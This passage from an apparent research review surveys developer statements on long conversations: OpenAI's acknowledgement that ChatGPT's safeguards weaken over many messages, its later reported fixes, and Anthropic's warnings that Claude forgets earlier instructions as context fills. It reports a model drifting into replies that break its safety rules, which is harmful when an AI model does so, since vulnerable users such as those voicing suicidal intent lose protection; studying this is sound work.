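Developers have published a few remarks about long conversations, but most are not about reasoning. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, the model correctly mentions a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

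This resembles the loss of a standing instruction in SEQUOR, except that the rule comes from training, not the user. It shows that OpenAI had seen behaviour change over a long exchange, but not that the model's logic or memory for facts had worsened, since a reply can break a safety rule and still be well reasoned. OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the length of the text.

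OpenAI later reported progress on the same problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm scenarios and by 16% in scenarios about harm to others. These figures come from internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. OpenAI wanted the model to recognise when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. This is closer to reasoning over a conversation, but it covers only one kind of information.

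Anthropic's statements are more relevant to reasoning. Anthropic makes the same point about declining recall on its engineering blog as in its developer guide, and adds that the decline occurs in every model, though more gently in some. It bases this on needle-in-a-haystack studies.

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its programming assistant, warns users that performance degrades as the context window fills, and that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions or making more mistakes. This describes a failure of constraint tracking in a product that people use for long sessions. But the warning is practical advice without measurements, and it attributes the problem to the amount of text, which in a coding session includes files and command output as well as conversation.
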